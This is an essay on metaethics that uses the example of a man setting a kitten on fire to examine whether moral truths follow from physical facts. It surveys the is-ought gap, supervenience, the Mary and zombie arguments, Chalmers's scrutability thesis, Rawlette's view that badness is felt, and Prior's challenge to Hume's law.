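# Can moral truths be derived from physical facts alone? The burning kitten and the is-ought gap

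## The kitten argument and what "follows from" can mean

The kitten argument belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, what (if anything) makes them true, and how anyone could know them. Metaethicists study what it is for anything to be wrong, and how wrongness could fit into a world of particles and fields, rather than whether a particular act, such as eating meat, is wrong. The argument descends from a short passage in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) about authors who slide from "is" to "ought". Philosophers often call the difficulty of justifying that step the is-ought gap.

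The kitten argument starts with a man who catches a kitten, pours lighter fluid over it and strikes a match because he thinks it will be funny. Physics can describe this in any amount of detail. Vapour mixes with oxygen and burns, heat breaks up the proteins in the skin, ions rush through the membranes of nerve cells, and signals run up the spinal cord to the brain. Even if the description covered every particle in the world, it would not contain the word "wrong", and it is hard to see how a reader could conclude from any or all of it that the man did something wrong. But he did, and almost everyone who hears the story believes so without hesitation.

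In the kitten argument, P is the complete physical description of the world in which the kitten burns, together with the laws of physics and the statement that nothing else exists. Q is the set of truths about what the kitten and the people present experience, most importantly that the kitten is in pain. W is the sentence "setting the kitten on fire is wrong".

The argument needs the statement that nothing else exists. Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Ethical Naturalism reredux*, imagined a world in which eating a pizza makes ten angels die in agony. Eating pizza might well be immoral there, even if every particle in the pizzeria were where it is here. The extra statement rules out such angels, but its wording must not settle the dispute in advance. If "nothing else" already excludes moral facts, anyone who believes in moral facts beyond physics will say that P is false. Hattiangadi (2018), in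 *Moral supervenience*, avoids this with a version on which nothing exists beyond what the rest of the description requires.

The argument then consists of four claims:

1. W is true.
2. W states a fact.
3. P fixes every fact.
4. W does not follow from P, and whatever P fixes follows from P.

These claims cannot all be true. If W is true and states a fact, then it is a fact that setting the kitten on fire is wrong. By claim 3, P fixes that fact. W therefore follows from P by the second half of claim 4, which contradicts the first half.

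Each claim is attractive when taken alone. Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, sets up a puzzle of the same kind about boiling babies for fun in "Knowing Right and Wrong", an essay for the Boston Review, and points out that on this matter agreement is close to universal. That is the case for claim 1. Claim 2 looks safe because W has the grammar of an ordinary statement, and people argue about moral matters as though one side could be mistaken. For claim 3, Byrne offers sand dunes. Particle physics has no word for a dune, but arrange bits of matter in a certain way and there is a dune, with nothing left to add. "Fixes" has this sense throughout: P fixes a fact when the fact is nothing in addition to what P describes. As for claim 4, a dropped stone has no obligation to fall. It just falls, and nature seems to contain only events of that sort. (Gilbert Harman's example of children who set a cat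 on fire is closer to the kitten in its details, but as the notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explain, Harman and Nicholas Sturgeon were arguing over whether moral facts explain anything.)

### Three senses of "follows"

Claim 4 is ambiguous because philosophers use "follows from" for at least three different relations. A sentence with no moral content, such as "there is water in the glass", helps to tell them apart. Suppose that a glass of water stands near the kitten. P contains the positions of some eight million billion billion molecules, each with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, inside a thin shell that is mostly silicon and oxygen, but it does not contain the words "water" and "glass".

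**Logical entailment** holds when the conclusion follows by logical form alone, whatever the non-logical words mean. If all kittens are mammals and Tom is a kitten, then Tom is a mammal, and the inference still works with any other nouns in place of "kitten" and "mammal". "There is water in the glass" does not follow logically from P, because if "water" meant whisky and every word in P kept its meaning, P would still be true but "there is water in the glass" would be false. "A kitten is on fire" does not follow logically from P for the same reason.

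W does not follow logically either, since the same trick works with "wrong". So the first half of claim 4 is correct in the logical sense. But the second half is false, because P fixes the facts about water, yet those facts do not follow logically from P. Weatherson makes the same point with furniture. No formally valid argument leads from the location of the wood in an office to the location of the desk, yet naturalists see no problem in talking about desks.

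An extra premise makes both inferences valid. With "a liquid of H2O molecules is water", the conclusion about water follows. With Q and a premise such as "causing pain for fun is wrong", W follows too. Philosophers call a premise that links descriptive facts to moral ones a bridge principle. The dispute is then about whether we can derive the bridge principle from P or from the meaning of the words, or have to add it as a separate moral assumption.

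**A priori entailment** holds when someone who understood all the words could work out the conclusion from the premises by reasoning, with no further observation. Here the water does much better. Imagine a reader of P with unlimited powers of calculation. She can work out that the molecules in the glass slide past one another at room temperature, that light passes through them, and that the same kind of molecule fills the lakes and falls from the clouds. If she understands the word "water", she knows that it applies to whatever stuff around here does these things. She concludes that there is water in the glass without leaving her chair. (She also has to know which part of the world counts as "here", which is why Hattiangadi adds to the description a marker for a person, a time and a place.)

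Even this derivation is disputed. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have defended derivations of this kind for ordinary large-scale facts. Thomas Polger argues that their defence fails and that water is itself a counterexample to the idea that a physicalist must be able to supply such derivations. The derivation is weakest where it relies on the reader's understanding of the word "water". People used the word competently for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and it is debatable how much of what the derivation needs was already part of their understanding.

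W looks harder to derive than truths about water, whether or not those follow from P. The same reader can work out that there was a fire, that it damaged tissue, that the man laughed and, if Q follows from P, that the kitten was in pain. It still seems possible for her to know all of this, understand "wrong" as well as any other adult, and wonder whether the act was wrong. This is roughly the thought behind G. E. Moore's open question argument of 1903. Understanding "water" tells her what role a substance must play to count as water. It is much less obvious that understanding "wrong" tells her which acts are wrong, since people who disagree about many moral questions seem to mean the same thing by the word.

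The remaining sense of "follows from" is **metaphysical necessitation**. P metaphysically necessitates a conclusion when there is no possible world (no complete way things could have been) in which P is true and the conclusion false, whether or not anyone could work this out. For example, it took laboratory work to discover that water is H2O, and reflecting on the word "water" could not have shown it. But "water" and "H2O" are two labels for the same stuff, so any world with H2O in the glass is a world with water in the glass. This holds even if Polger is right and the conclusion can't be derived by reflection alone.

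Philosophers of mind have debated for decades how these last two senses are related. A physicalist, in Howell's (2015) sense, holds that the physical truths necessitate everything. A priori physicalists add that an ideal reasoner could deduce the rest from them. A posteriori physicalists reply that a failure to deduce something from the physical truths does not show that they do not necessitate it. If they are right, the second half of claim 4 is false in the a priori sense, and the kitten argument fails at that point.

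In the metaphysical sense, the second half of claim 4 holds, since a fact that is nothing in addition to P cannot be missing where P is true. The first half is harder to defend, because it now requires a possible world with the same particles, the same man and the same burning kitten, in which the man does nothing wrong. Most philosophers think there is no such world, because they accept supervenience, the view that no two possible situations differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Hattiangadi gives the example of Martin Luther King. Anyone exactly like King in every natural respect would have done what King did, in the same circumstances and with the same intentions, and would also be a good person.

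Suppose that W is true in the world where the kitten burns, and that P settles all the non-moral facts of that world, including Q. Then every other world where P is true is the same in all non-moral respects. By supervenience, it is also the same in all moral respects, so W is true there too. P therefore necessitates W. The assumption that P settles Q is a large one, but someone who doubts that facts about particles settle facts about pain can run the argument from P and Q together.

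Supervenience does have critics. Weatherson defends it with a challenge: describe a situation in which human beings are just as they are and torturing their young is acceptable. He thinks no stipulation can make the torture acceptable. Hattiangadi draws on Allison Hills for a different explanation, that moral disgust stops people from imagining such a situation. If so, their failure to imagine it is little evidence that it is impossible. She prefers a milder case, in which two worlds match in every natural detail but killing one person to save five is permissible in only one of them. That is easier to imagine, and if such a pair is possible, supervenience fails. But her argument assumes that moral facts are something beyond the natural facts, which a naturalist will not grant. It also doesn't obviously help with the kitten, since she allows that there may be limits that rule out the most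 horrific cases.

So the four claims make a puzzle mainly when "follows" means "follows a priori". If it means "follows logically", the gap is real, but there is also a gap between facts about particles and facts about desks. If it means "follows with metaphysical necessity", most people who believe W also believe there is no gap.

### Wittgenstein's book of facts

A vivid early version of the argument comes from a 1929 talk, published after its author's death. In *Lecture on Ethics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1965) asked his audience to imagine an omniscient person who knows the movements of all bodies in the world and the states of mind of every human being who ever lived, and who writes all of this down in a big book. Wittgenstein argued that this book, though it contains the whole description of the world, would contain no ethical judgement and nothing that would logically imply one. It would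 describe a murder in every physical and psychological detail, but the murder would be "on exactly the same level" as any other event, such as the falling of a stone. A reader might feel rage, and the book might record the rage of other people who heard the news, but these reactions are also only facts.

Wittgenstein's book includes states of mind. He mentions only human ones, so the kitten's pain would need to be added, but otherwise the book contains both P and Q. Because it includes pain as well as particles, his claim that the ethics is still missing does not depend on any mystery about how one arises from the other.

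He allows that the book contains all relative judgements of value, which use words like "good" and "right" to measure something against a standard already chosen. A good runner is one who covers a certain number of miles in a certain number of minutes, and the right road to Granchester is the one that gets you there soonest. These judgements are really statements of fact. Absolute judgements do not depend on what a person wants. If a man plays tennis badly and says that he does not want to play any better, there is nothing more to say to him. But if he tells a preposterous lie and says that he does not want to behave any better, people answer that he ought to want to. W is absolute in this sense, as nobody withdraws it on learning that the man with the matches had no wish to be kind.

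This distinction also bears on an example that Weatherson uses against the gap. If X scored 264 and Y scored 279, someone who knows that the game is cricket can conclude that Y won, and someone who knows that it is golf can conclude that X won. They need the concept of victory in that game, but Weatherson denies that having a concept means relying on a hidden premise. Similarly, he says, baseball statistics are enough to show that Nomar Garciaparra was a better hitter than Mario Mendoza, even to someone who cannot define "better hitter". Perhaps, then, P and a grasp of the concept "wrong" are enough for W. Matt Evans, whose challenge to naturalists had prompted the post, replied that the statistics rank the hitters only because everybody knows what a batter is trying to do. "Better" is then being used in Wittgenstein's relative sense. The baseball case shows that facts and a concept can yield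 an evaluation, contrary to the view that no evaluation can follow from facts. It leaves open whether "wrong" works in the same way with no agreed purpose behind it.

Wittgenstein gives less argument for his conclusion than its fame suggests, and says that it seems to him quite obvious. The support he does offer is an account of absolute value, on which an absolutely right road would be one that everybody, on seeing it, would with logical necessity have to take or be ashamed of not taking. He holds that no state of affairs has that power, so there is no such value. But this standard is very demanding. A man who burns kittens and feels no shame has still done wrong, on the ordinary understanding of the word, and W does not seem to imply anything about what he must feel.

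The story is also circular. The book contains every true proposition that anyone can make. If W is a true proposition, the book contains it by definition, so its absence is evidence only for someone who already thinks W is not a proposition. Wittgenstein did think so. He held that ethical sentences are nonsense because they try to go beyond the world and meaningful language, though he respected the urge to utter them. He foresaw the reply that philosophers had merely not yet found the right analysis of ethical words, and answered that he would reject any analysis that made sense, precisely because it made sense. Few later philosophers went that far, and the story of the book has outlasted his explanation of why it contains no ethics.

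### Which claim each position gives up

Wittgenstein gave up claim 2, so he also had to give up claim 1, since nonsense is not true. The other positions in metaethics differ in which claim they reject.

Moral naturalism is the view that there are moral facts and that they are natural facts. Natural facts are usually understood as facts that scientific methods can tell us about, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) concludes that the definition is "a bit of a muddle". Naturalists accept claims 1 to 3 of the kitten argument and dispute claim 4. Analytic naturalists think that naturalism is true because of what moral words mean. They reject the first half of claim 4 and hold that a reader of P who fully understood "wrong" and thought for long enough could work out W. If she seems unable to, they say, that is because the meaning is too complicated to be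 obvious.

Synthetic naturalists think people have to discover that naturalism is true, as they discovered that water is H2O. They can agree that no one could reason from P to W, but they reject the second half of claim 4, which says that whatever P fixes must follow from it a priori. *Mind-body meets metaethics* (Yetter-Chappell and Yetter-Chappell 2013) develops a reply of this kind for naturalists, borrowed from the debate about consciousness, on which there are two families of concepts, moral and natural, but only one family of facts.

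Non-naturalists reject claim 3. They hold that moral facts exist in addition to the natural facts and are, in the phrase of *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, "sui generis irreducibly normative facts" (*sui generis* means "of its own kind"). On their view, P describes the physical facts completely but leaves out the wrongness. Most non-naturalists accept supervenience, so they also think that P necessitates W, meaning that no possible world has the same burning kitten without the wrongness, even though the wrongness is a further fact. Critics ask why the wrongness must always accompany the physical facts if the two are separate, and this difficulty leads Hattiangadi to advise non-naturalists to drop supervenience. Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, argues that if "is" and "ought" express different relations, as ordinary speech suggests,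 then the morality of duties does not lie wholly within the natural world. Believers who trace wrongness to God's commands also reject claim 3, but they add something supernatural, whereas Moore added something non-natural.

Expressivists reject claim 2. They think moral sentences express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts, so W is closer to "boo to burning kittens!" than to "the kitten is grey". This would explain why W does not follow from P. Error theorists reject claim 1. They think W is meant to state a fact but that there are no facts of that kind, much as astrologers make claims about planetary influences that do not exist. On their view, it does not follow that burning the kitten is morally fine, because that is also a moral claim and equally untrue.

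Constructivists are harder to classify. They think moral truths depend on what agents would accept under suitable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts them as anti-realists because this makes morality depend on someone's stance. But none of the four claims requires moral facts to be independent of what anyone thinks. A constructivist can say that W is true, that it states a fact about what such agents would reject, and that P fixes this fact because P fixes how they would respond. This account runs into difficulty if the suitable conditions include being "reasonable" or "fair", since P doesn't contain those words, just as it doesn't contain "wrong".

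PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020 give a rough idea of how many professional philosophers favor each way out. The question about morality received 1,024 usable answers. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one view, and about 18% gave another answer, so the percentages in the column do not add up to 100.

| Position | Claim it gives up | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism, analytic | 4, first half | 31.6% (both kinds of naturalism) |
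| Naturalist realism, synthetic | 4, second half | included above |
| Non-naturalism | 3 | 26.6% |
| Constructivism | usually 4 | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 2 | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 1 | 5.3% |

None of the ways out has a majority. Other questions in the survey bear more directly on individual claims. About 69% accepted or leaned towards cognitivism, the view that moral judgements can be true or false, which is most of what claim 2 needs. About 52% favoured physicalism about the mind, which is claim 3 limited to mental facts. The survey had no question on whether naturalists were analytic or synthetic, so it doesn't show how many philosophers think that a clever enough reader of P could work out that the man did wrong.

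## How much a full physical description contains, from particles to pain

The inference from P to W depends on the kitten's pain. If the man had set fire to a wind-up toy covered in fur, he would only have ruined a toy. The first step of the inference goes from P to Q, which includes the truth that the kitten is in pain, and the second goes from P and Q together to W. Someone who reads a list of particle positions and can't find the wrongness in it may be stuck at either step. If she can't get from the particles to the pain, her difficulty is the mind-body problem, which she would face even if she had never thought about morality.

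### From particles to dunes

*Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson, 2001) gives the fullest account of how a reader of P could reach everyday truths. It starts with the truths of microphysics, a clause stating that there is nothing else, the truths about experience, and a "you are here" marker. The first two correspond to P.

The reader first works within physics. From the positions, masses and velocities of the particles in a region, she calculates how dense each part of it is, what shapes the matter forms, which parts move together as one body, and how the whole came to be there. This changes only the scale of the description. Then she applies ordinary words to the result. Suppose she has worked out that a long heap of quartz grains, with a gentle slope facing the wind and a steep slope behind, creeps forward as the wind lifts grains off the gentle slope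 and drops them down the steep one. If she understands "sand dune", she knows that this is one. Likewise, if she calculates that the molecules in a pan of water are moving fast enough for pockets of vapour to form inside the liquid, rise and burst at the surface, she knows that the water is boiling, because boiling is nothing more than this.

She can do this without a definition of "dune". Chalmers and Jackson give an example from the theory of knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most people conclude that Smith does not *know* it. They reach this verdict by reflecting on the description, even though four decades of attempts had produced no generally accepted definition of "knowledge". If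 people can work out such truths without a definition, then a failure to define "wrong" in physical or psychological words would not show that nobody could work out W.

*Blocking the A Priori Passage* disputes the account, arguing that the reader needs principles linking the microscopic level to the everyday one, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot explain how she gets them without making their claim trivial. If this objection helps anyone, it helps the moral naturalist. The need for such principles is no sign that wrongness is special if even truths about dunes require them. Chalmers and Jackson make no claim about W, since they restrict their thesis to truths outside the psychological, social and evaluative domains.

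### Why pain may be different

Byrne's Boston Review essay lists a lively lobster alongside dunes and boiling water. The reader of P can work out that the lobster is alive and that it thrashes when a cook lowers it into the pan. It is harder to work out whether boiling hurts it, and it isn't clear that more physics would help. P describes what things are made of, how they move and what makes them move, which is all there is to a dune. Pain makes a kitten scream and run, but it also feels like something, and it is hard to see how she could derive truths about feeling from truths about movement.

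Two well-known arguments against physicalism rely on this difficulty. Frank Jackson published one in 1982. In it, Mary, a scientist, has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical truth about colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. Then someone shows her a ripe tomato.

1. Before she sees the tomato, Mary knows every physical truth about seeing red.
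2. When she sees it, she learns a further truth, namely what seeing red is like.
3. So there is a truth about experience that she could not work out from the physical truths.
4. If the physical facts were all the facts, she could have worked it out.
5. So the physical facts are not all the facts.

Mary's counterpart in the kitten case is a reader of P who was born unable to feel pain, a rare medical condition. She would know which of the kitten's nerves fired and for how long, but apparently not what the burning felt like to the kitten.

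The other argument uses zombies, which in philosophy are exact physical copies of conscious beings that have no experiences at all. *Describing zombies* sets out the version from David Chalmers's 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Our world contains conscious experience.
2. A world with the same physics in every detail, but without that experience, is logically possible.
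3. So consciousness is something extra, which the physical facts leave open.
4. So materialism (another name for physicalism) is false.

When Chalmers calls the zombie world "logically possible," he means that someone who fully understood the words could not rule it out by reasoning, so line 2 denies that P entails Q a priori. This standard is stricter than consistency in logical form, which even "some bachelors are married" meets.

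In the zombie world the man strikes the same match and the kitten makes the same sounds, but it feels no pain and he feels no amusement. It is hard to believe that he has done wrong. So if such a world is possible, P alone does not necessitate W, and W must supervene on P and Q together. Chalmers and Jackson note that if the kitten's pain is real and the physical facts do not entail it, then a physical description that ends with "and nothing else exists" is false, because it leaves out the pain. A dualist, who thinks that experience is more than physical, must therefore add Q to the description before that clause.

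Some physicalists deny that there is any a priori gap between P and Q. Daniel Dennett argues that people who picture Mary's surprise have not pictured her knowing everything. David Lewis holds that Mary gains an ability, to recognise and imagine red, but learns no new truth. On such views, pain is whatever state is caused by tissue damage and causes flinching, screaming and so on. The reader of P can find such a state in the kitten much as she found the dune. Many people think this leaves out the hurting, which is what made the burning terrible. Jackson, however, later gave up the conclusion of his own argument and became a physicalist.

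Other physicalists accept the gap and deny line 4 of the Mary argument. Chalmers, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, describes their approach, the phenomenal concept strategy, as locating the gap in how people think about consciousness rather than in consciousness itself. Carruthers and Veillet defend it in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. On one version, people acquire the concept of pain by being in pain and recognising the feeling when it comes back. A concept acquired that way has no built-in connection to concepts of nerves or ions, so no reasoning leads from one to the other, even if both pick out the same state. On this view, P necessitates Q although no one could deduce Q from P, and Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

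The phenomenal concept strategy has to treat pain differently from water. Enough information about H2O lets the reader conclude that a glass contains water, but on this strategy no amount of physical information lets the reader conclude that someone is in pain. Chalmers objects with a dilemma about the special feature that is supposed to make concepts like *pain* isolated. If physical duplicates of us could lack that feature, physics does not explain it. If they could not, then zombies have it too, and it cannot explain why we know something about our experience that zombies don't. A physicalist can answer that a zombie would be in the same position as us and just as puzzled, and that only people who already believe zombies lack something would describe the case differently. The dispute is still open, but we can ask about W without settling it, by adding Q to the description.

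### Chalmers on moral truths

Chalmers took up the question of moral truths in *Constructing the World* (2012), which defends the thesis that all truths are "scrutable" from a small base of truths. As his *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* defines it, a priori scrutability is the same as a priori entailment. His proposed base is the one from his paper with Jackson. He also imagines a device called the Cosmoscope, which stores the whole base, does the heavy calculation and lets its user find out what any subject's experience is like, including the burning kitten's.

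Moral truths are one of Chalmers's hard cases. Suppose that two ideal reasoners have used the Cosmoscope and agree about every particle and every pain, but still disagree about whether the man did wrong. Then W seems not to follow from what they agree on. *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths*, a 2010 blog post, quotes Chalmers's answer from a draft of the book. He is not sure that such a disagreement is possible, since one of the two may be reasoning badly, or they may mean different things by "wrong". But if it is possible, he thinks the natural conclusion is that there is no fact about who is right, and so no moral truth that the base leaves out. A relativist would say that W is true by some standard, and that by the same standard it follows from the base. A "hardline" realism does clearly clash with his thesis, because it holds that some moral truths are unknowable even to an ideal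 reasoner who has all the non-moral truths. Chalmers finds this view unattractive, because he thinks the best reason to be a realist is that people seem to know some moral truths.

Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, objects that Chalmers has changed the base. Chalmers asks whether moral truths follow from "non-moral truths" because that is the easier question, but non-moral truths include truths about what people intend, how their societies work and what it is reasonable to believe. It is also disputed whether those truths follow from physics and experience. This matters a little for the kitten, since W depends partly on the man's reason for lighting the match, which is a truth about intention.

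Hunt's other objection concerns theories on which people learn moral truths through their emotions. Chalmers replies that an ideal reasoner would then need "a big heart as well as a big brain". Hunt answers that some emotions exclude others, as joviality excludes reverence, so no single person could feel everything needed to learn every moral truth. Even if so, a reasoner would need to feel only pity or horror to learn W.

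A more serious problem is that Chalmers's thesis could be true of W without closing the gap. A realist can hold that people know that W is true through a moral principle, such as "causing pain for fun is wrong", which they did not get from any description. If that principle is evident on reflection, as early twentieth-century intuitionists thought moral principles were, an ideal reasoner can use it to know that if P and Q are true, so is W. Chalmers's thesis then holds for W, but the reasoner has relied on a bridge principle. If the principle is not evident on reflection, Chalmers can still add normative truths to the base, but that concedes that the base was not enough without them.

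Mehta, in *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, compares the gap between physical facts and pain with the gap between non-normative facts and goodness. Understanding "water" gives us a condition for being water, and H2O turns out to meet it. Mehta grants that understanding "pain" or "goodness" gives us no such condition. Whatever non-normative facts someone learns about a thing, she can still sensibly ask whether it is good. On his account, a gap of this kind shows only that a concept is basic, meaning that it isn't built out of other concepts. A basic concept may still refer to something unmysterious, so Mehta doesn't conclude that goodness is beyond nature.

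If Mehta is right that more non-normative information never helps, then adding Q helps only if some truths in Q are already normative. The same issue arises in constructing a moral Mary, a possibility that Yetter-Chappell and Yetter-Chappell examine. Jackson's Mary had never seen red, but it is hard to say what a moral Mary who knew all of P and Q would have missed, unless people experience badness the way they experience red.

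### Badness as something felt

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette thinks that they do, and argues for it in her 2016 book *The Feeling of Value*. In her terms, something is intrinsically bad if it is bad in itself, apart from its effects. As Rawlette's précis of *The Feeling of Value* presents the argument, it comes to this:

1. Pain has a felt quality that nobody can describe accurately without calling it bad.
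2. People get their concept of intrinsic badness from feeling this quality, and to be intrinsically bad is to have it.
3. The burning kitten's pain has this quality.
4. So the kitten's pain is intrinsically bad.

Line 3 belongs to Q, and lines 1 and 2 are about a feeling and a concept. If the argument works, a value follows from Q without any separate moral assumption. The value is also objective in one sense. In a passage that *Why I don't believe in subjectivism* (2025) quotes from the book, Rawlette writes that moral facts depend on minds, because pain does, but not on whether anyone judges them to be true.

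Rawlette's evidence includes medical cases. Some patients on morphine, or with certain brain lesions, report that they still feel the sensation but that it no longer feels bad, so the badness seems to be a separate part of the experience. Paul Brand, who treated people with leprosy, made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned patients when they were damaging hands and feet that could no longer feel pain, but the patients carried on regardless. When his team tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette concludes that the mind needs a signal that is both felt and motivating, and that pain is such a signal because it is intrinsically bad.

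One objection is that "I want this to stop" does not mean "this is bad". The medical cases fit either description, since a patient who no longer minds a sensation may have stopped feeling it as bad or may only have stopped wanting it to end. Pain moved Brand's patients to switch off a device that was protecting their fingers. Rawlette can say that their pain really was bad and that losing a finger was worse, but someone who thinks that pain only motivates would have predicted the same behaviour.

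Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, generalizes the objection, using pleasure as the example. He imagines a nihilist who agrees that pleasure feels good, even by definition, and that people can't be mistaken about how it feels. The nihilist can accept all this without accepting that pleasure *is* good, in the sense that anyone has reason to promote it. "Feels good" describes an experience, and Carlsmith says that direct acquaintance with an experience gets us only "more 'is'". Likewise, the nihilist can agree that burning feels terrible to the kitten but deny that this gives anyone a reason to do anything.

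Rawlette answers that intrinsic goodness and pleasantness are the same property by definition. As Carlsmith points out, the argument then rests entirely on this definition, and direct acquaintance with the feeling does little to show that the definition is correct. Rawlette defends the definition by arguing that it would be incoherent to say that unpleasant feelings are intrinsically good in every way. That may be true, but the nihilist says that such feelings are neither good nor bad, which is bizarre but doesn't sound like a contradiction.

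The other objection is that even if Rawlette is right that the kitten's pain is bad, this does not yet give the man a duty to the kitten. He doesn't feel its pain, and a critic may say that a pain's badness gives a reason only to the one who has it. Rawlette offers three replies. First, when she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who could help ought to, not merely that she has a reason to get rid of it. Second, the felt badness doesn't refer to any particular person, and it bears on actions only because they can cause or prevent it, which is as true of other people's actions as of one's own. Third, she thinks that a person's identity over time is only a web of connected experiences, desires and beliefs. If these connections are too slight to make one's own future pain matter specially, one has as much reason to prevent a stranger's pain as one's own pain tomorrow. She put the conclusion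 more bluntly in her 2008 dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (written as Sharon Hewitt), where she called it arbitrary to pursue anything but the greatest total balance of good over bad experience for everyone.

None of these replies seems decisive. How a pain feels to the sufferer is weak evidence about what strangers have reason to do. If the feeling contains no reference to any particular person, it may give everyone a reason to respond, but it may equally give no one a reason. The argument from identity is the strongest, but its premise can also support a different conclusion. Someone who accepts that nothing deep connects her to the person who will wake up in her bed tomorrow might conclude that she has less reason to care about that person's pain, rather than more reason to care about the kitten's.

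Badness also differs from wrongness. If lightning starts a fire in a barn and a kitten burns, its pain is as bad as the pain the man caused, but nobody has done anything wrong. Rawlette derives wrongness from badness through utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce the best balance of good experience over bad. On her version, the man's amusement is intrinsically good and counts in his favour, though the kitten's agony outweighs it and a taste for cruelty does great harm in the long run. Many people who accept W would say that his enjoyment makes the act worse, if anything, and that a stadium full of equally amused spectators would not excuse it at all.

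How much of the gap between P and W is about consciousness depends on whether the Mary and zombie arguments succeed. If the reader of P can work out that the kitten is in pain, the whole gap is moral. If she can't, part of the gap is that she can't learn from P that anything hurts, and adding Q closes that part. But Wittgenstein's book of facts already included Q, and he still found no ethics in it. Even with a complete record of the kitten's agony, the reader has to get from "this hurts" to "this is bad", then to "he had a reason not to do it", and then to "he did wrong". Rawlette argues mainly for the first step, and the nihilist can still resist it.

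## Whether logic forbids deriving an ought from an is

Hume made his remark about "is" and "ought" at the end of section 3.1.1 of the *Treatise*. He wrote that every moral system he had read starts with ordinary reasoning, proving that God exists or describing human affairs, and then switches without notice from "is" to "ought". Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume asked for an explanation of how it could be deduced from entirely different premises, a deduction that he said "seems altogether inconceivable". He thought that a little attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

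Philosophers disagree about whether Hume meant that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" or only that authors must explain how they do it. The milder reading became popular after 1959, when Alasdair MacIntyre argued that Hume takes this step himself. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu gives the example of what Hume called the monkish virtues, such as celibacy, fasting and self-denial. Hume concludes that they are vices because they harm and displease the people who have them and everyone else, which looks like deriving an "ought" from an "is".

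Qu answers that Hume was relying on a further premise, that any trait harmful and disagreeable to its owner and to others is a vice. Hume says something close to this just beforehand, and since the premise is itself moral, the inference does not derive an ought from an is alone. Qu thinks Hume's polite tone settles little, because Hume was just as polite when he invited readers to produce the reasoning behind induction (the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones), and he clearly believed there was none. Also, no one would say that an author's system had been subverted if it needed only one more step.

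MacIntyre had argued that the extra premise could only be a compressed definition, with no moral content of its own. Charles Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* (2010), thinks Hume did have such a definition. Hume defines virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator the pleasing feeling of approval. If that is what "virtue" means, anyone who knows what spectators feel can work out which qualities are virtues. So unless Hume contradicted himself, he was not denying that the meaning of a moral word could connect it to the facts. Pigden concludes that Hume's point was about logic alone. Qu takes Hume to have ruled out probable inference as well as deduction, in which case P would not even make W likely. Hume's one paragraph is probably not enough to settle which reading is right, but the claim about logic is the one philosophers have tried to prove.

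### Two models of the same fire

Reinterpreting "water" to mean whisky showed that truths about water do not follow logically from P. The same method works for "wrong" and can be made into a proof with a little care.

In logic, a model is a collection of objects together with an interpretation of every non-logical word, which determines the object each name refers to and the objects each predicate applies to. A conclusion follows logically from some premises if it is true in every model where all the premises are true. One model in which P is true and W is false is therefore enough to show that W does not follow from P.

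Let the objects be everything in the kitten's world, including particles, regions of space and events, and let *b* name the event of the man setting the kitten on fire. W then becomes "*b* is wrong". To make the derivation easier, we can add Q to the premises, along with the sentences "*b* is a burning" and "the man did *b* for fun".

In model 1, every word applies to what it really applies to, so "wrong" applies to *b* and all other wrong acts. Model 2 has the same objects and the same interpretation of every word except "wrong", which now applies to all and only the things made of gold.

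The truth of a sentence in a model depends only on the objects and on the interpretation of the words in that sentence. "Wrong" does not occur in any of the premises, so they are all true in both models. But W is true in model 1 and false in model 2, because a burning is not made of gold. So W does not follow logically from P, or from P and Q together. I chose gold because P includes the statement that nothing else exists. Even if that means there are no properties beyond the physical ones, it is true in model 2, since being made of gold is a physical property.

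Model 2 is the kitten's world with one word used differently, not a possible world in which it is fine to burn kittens, so the proof is compatible with supervenience. Charles Pigden makes the same point in a review of recent work on the subject, *Barriers to Entailment* (2025). If the non-moral facts necessitate the moral ones, then some sentence of the form "if these are the non-moral facts, then this act is wrong" is a necessary truth, but not a truth of logic.

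### Prior's dilemma

Hume's law, as philosophers now use the phrase, is more general than this. It denies that any "ought" conclusion follows from "is" premises, whatever the conclusion is. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior had defended the law as a young man, and then attacked it in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960) with arguments like this one:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either tea-drinking is common in England or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

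The argument is valid because "A or B" follows from A whatever B is. In another example, he starts from the premise that undertakers are church officers and concludes that if church officers ought to be reverent, then undertakers ought to be too.

A defender of Hume's law will want to say that the conclusion of the tea argument is not really moral. But then Prior can use it as a premise:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
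- Either tea-drinking is common in England or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument, which I will call the coffee-drinkers' argument, is also valid, and its conclusion is moral if anything is. So if every sentence is either moral or non-moral, one of the two arguments breaks Hume's law. The tea argument breaks it if the either-or sentence is moral, and the coffee-drinkers' argument breaks it if the sentence is non-moral.

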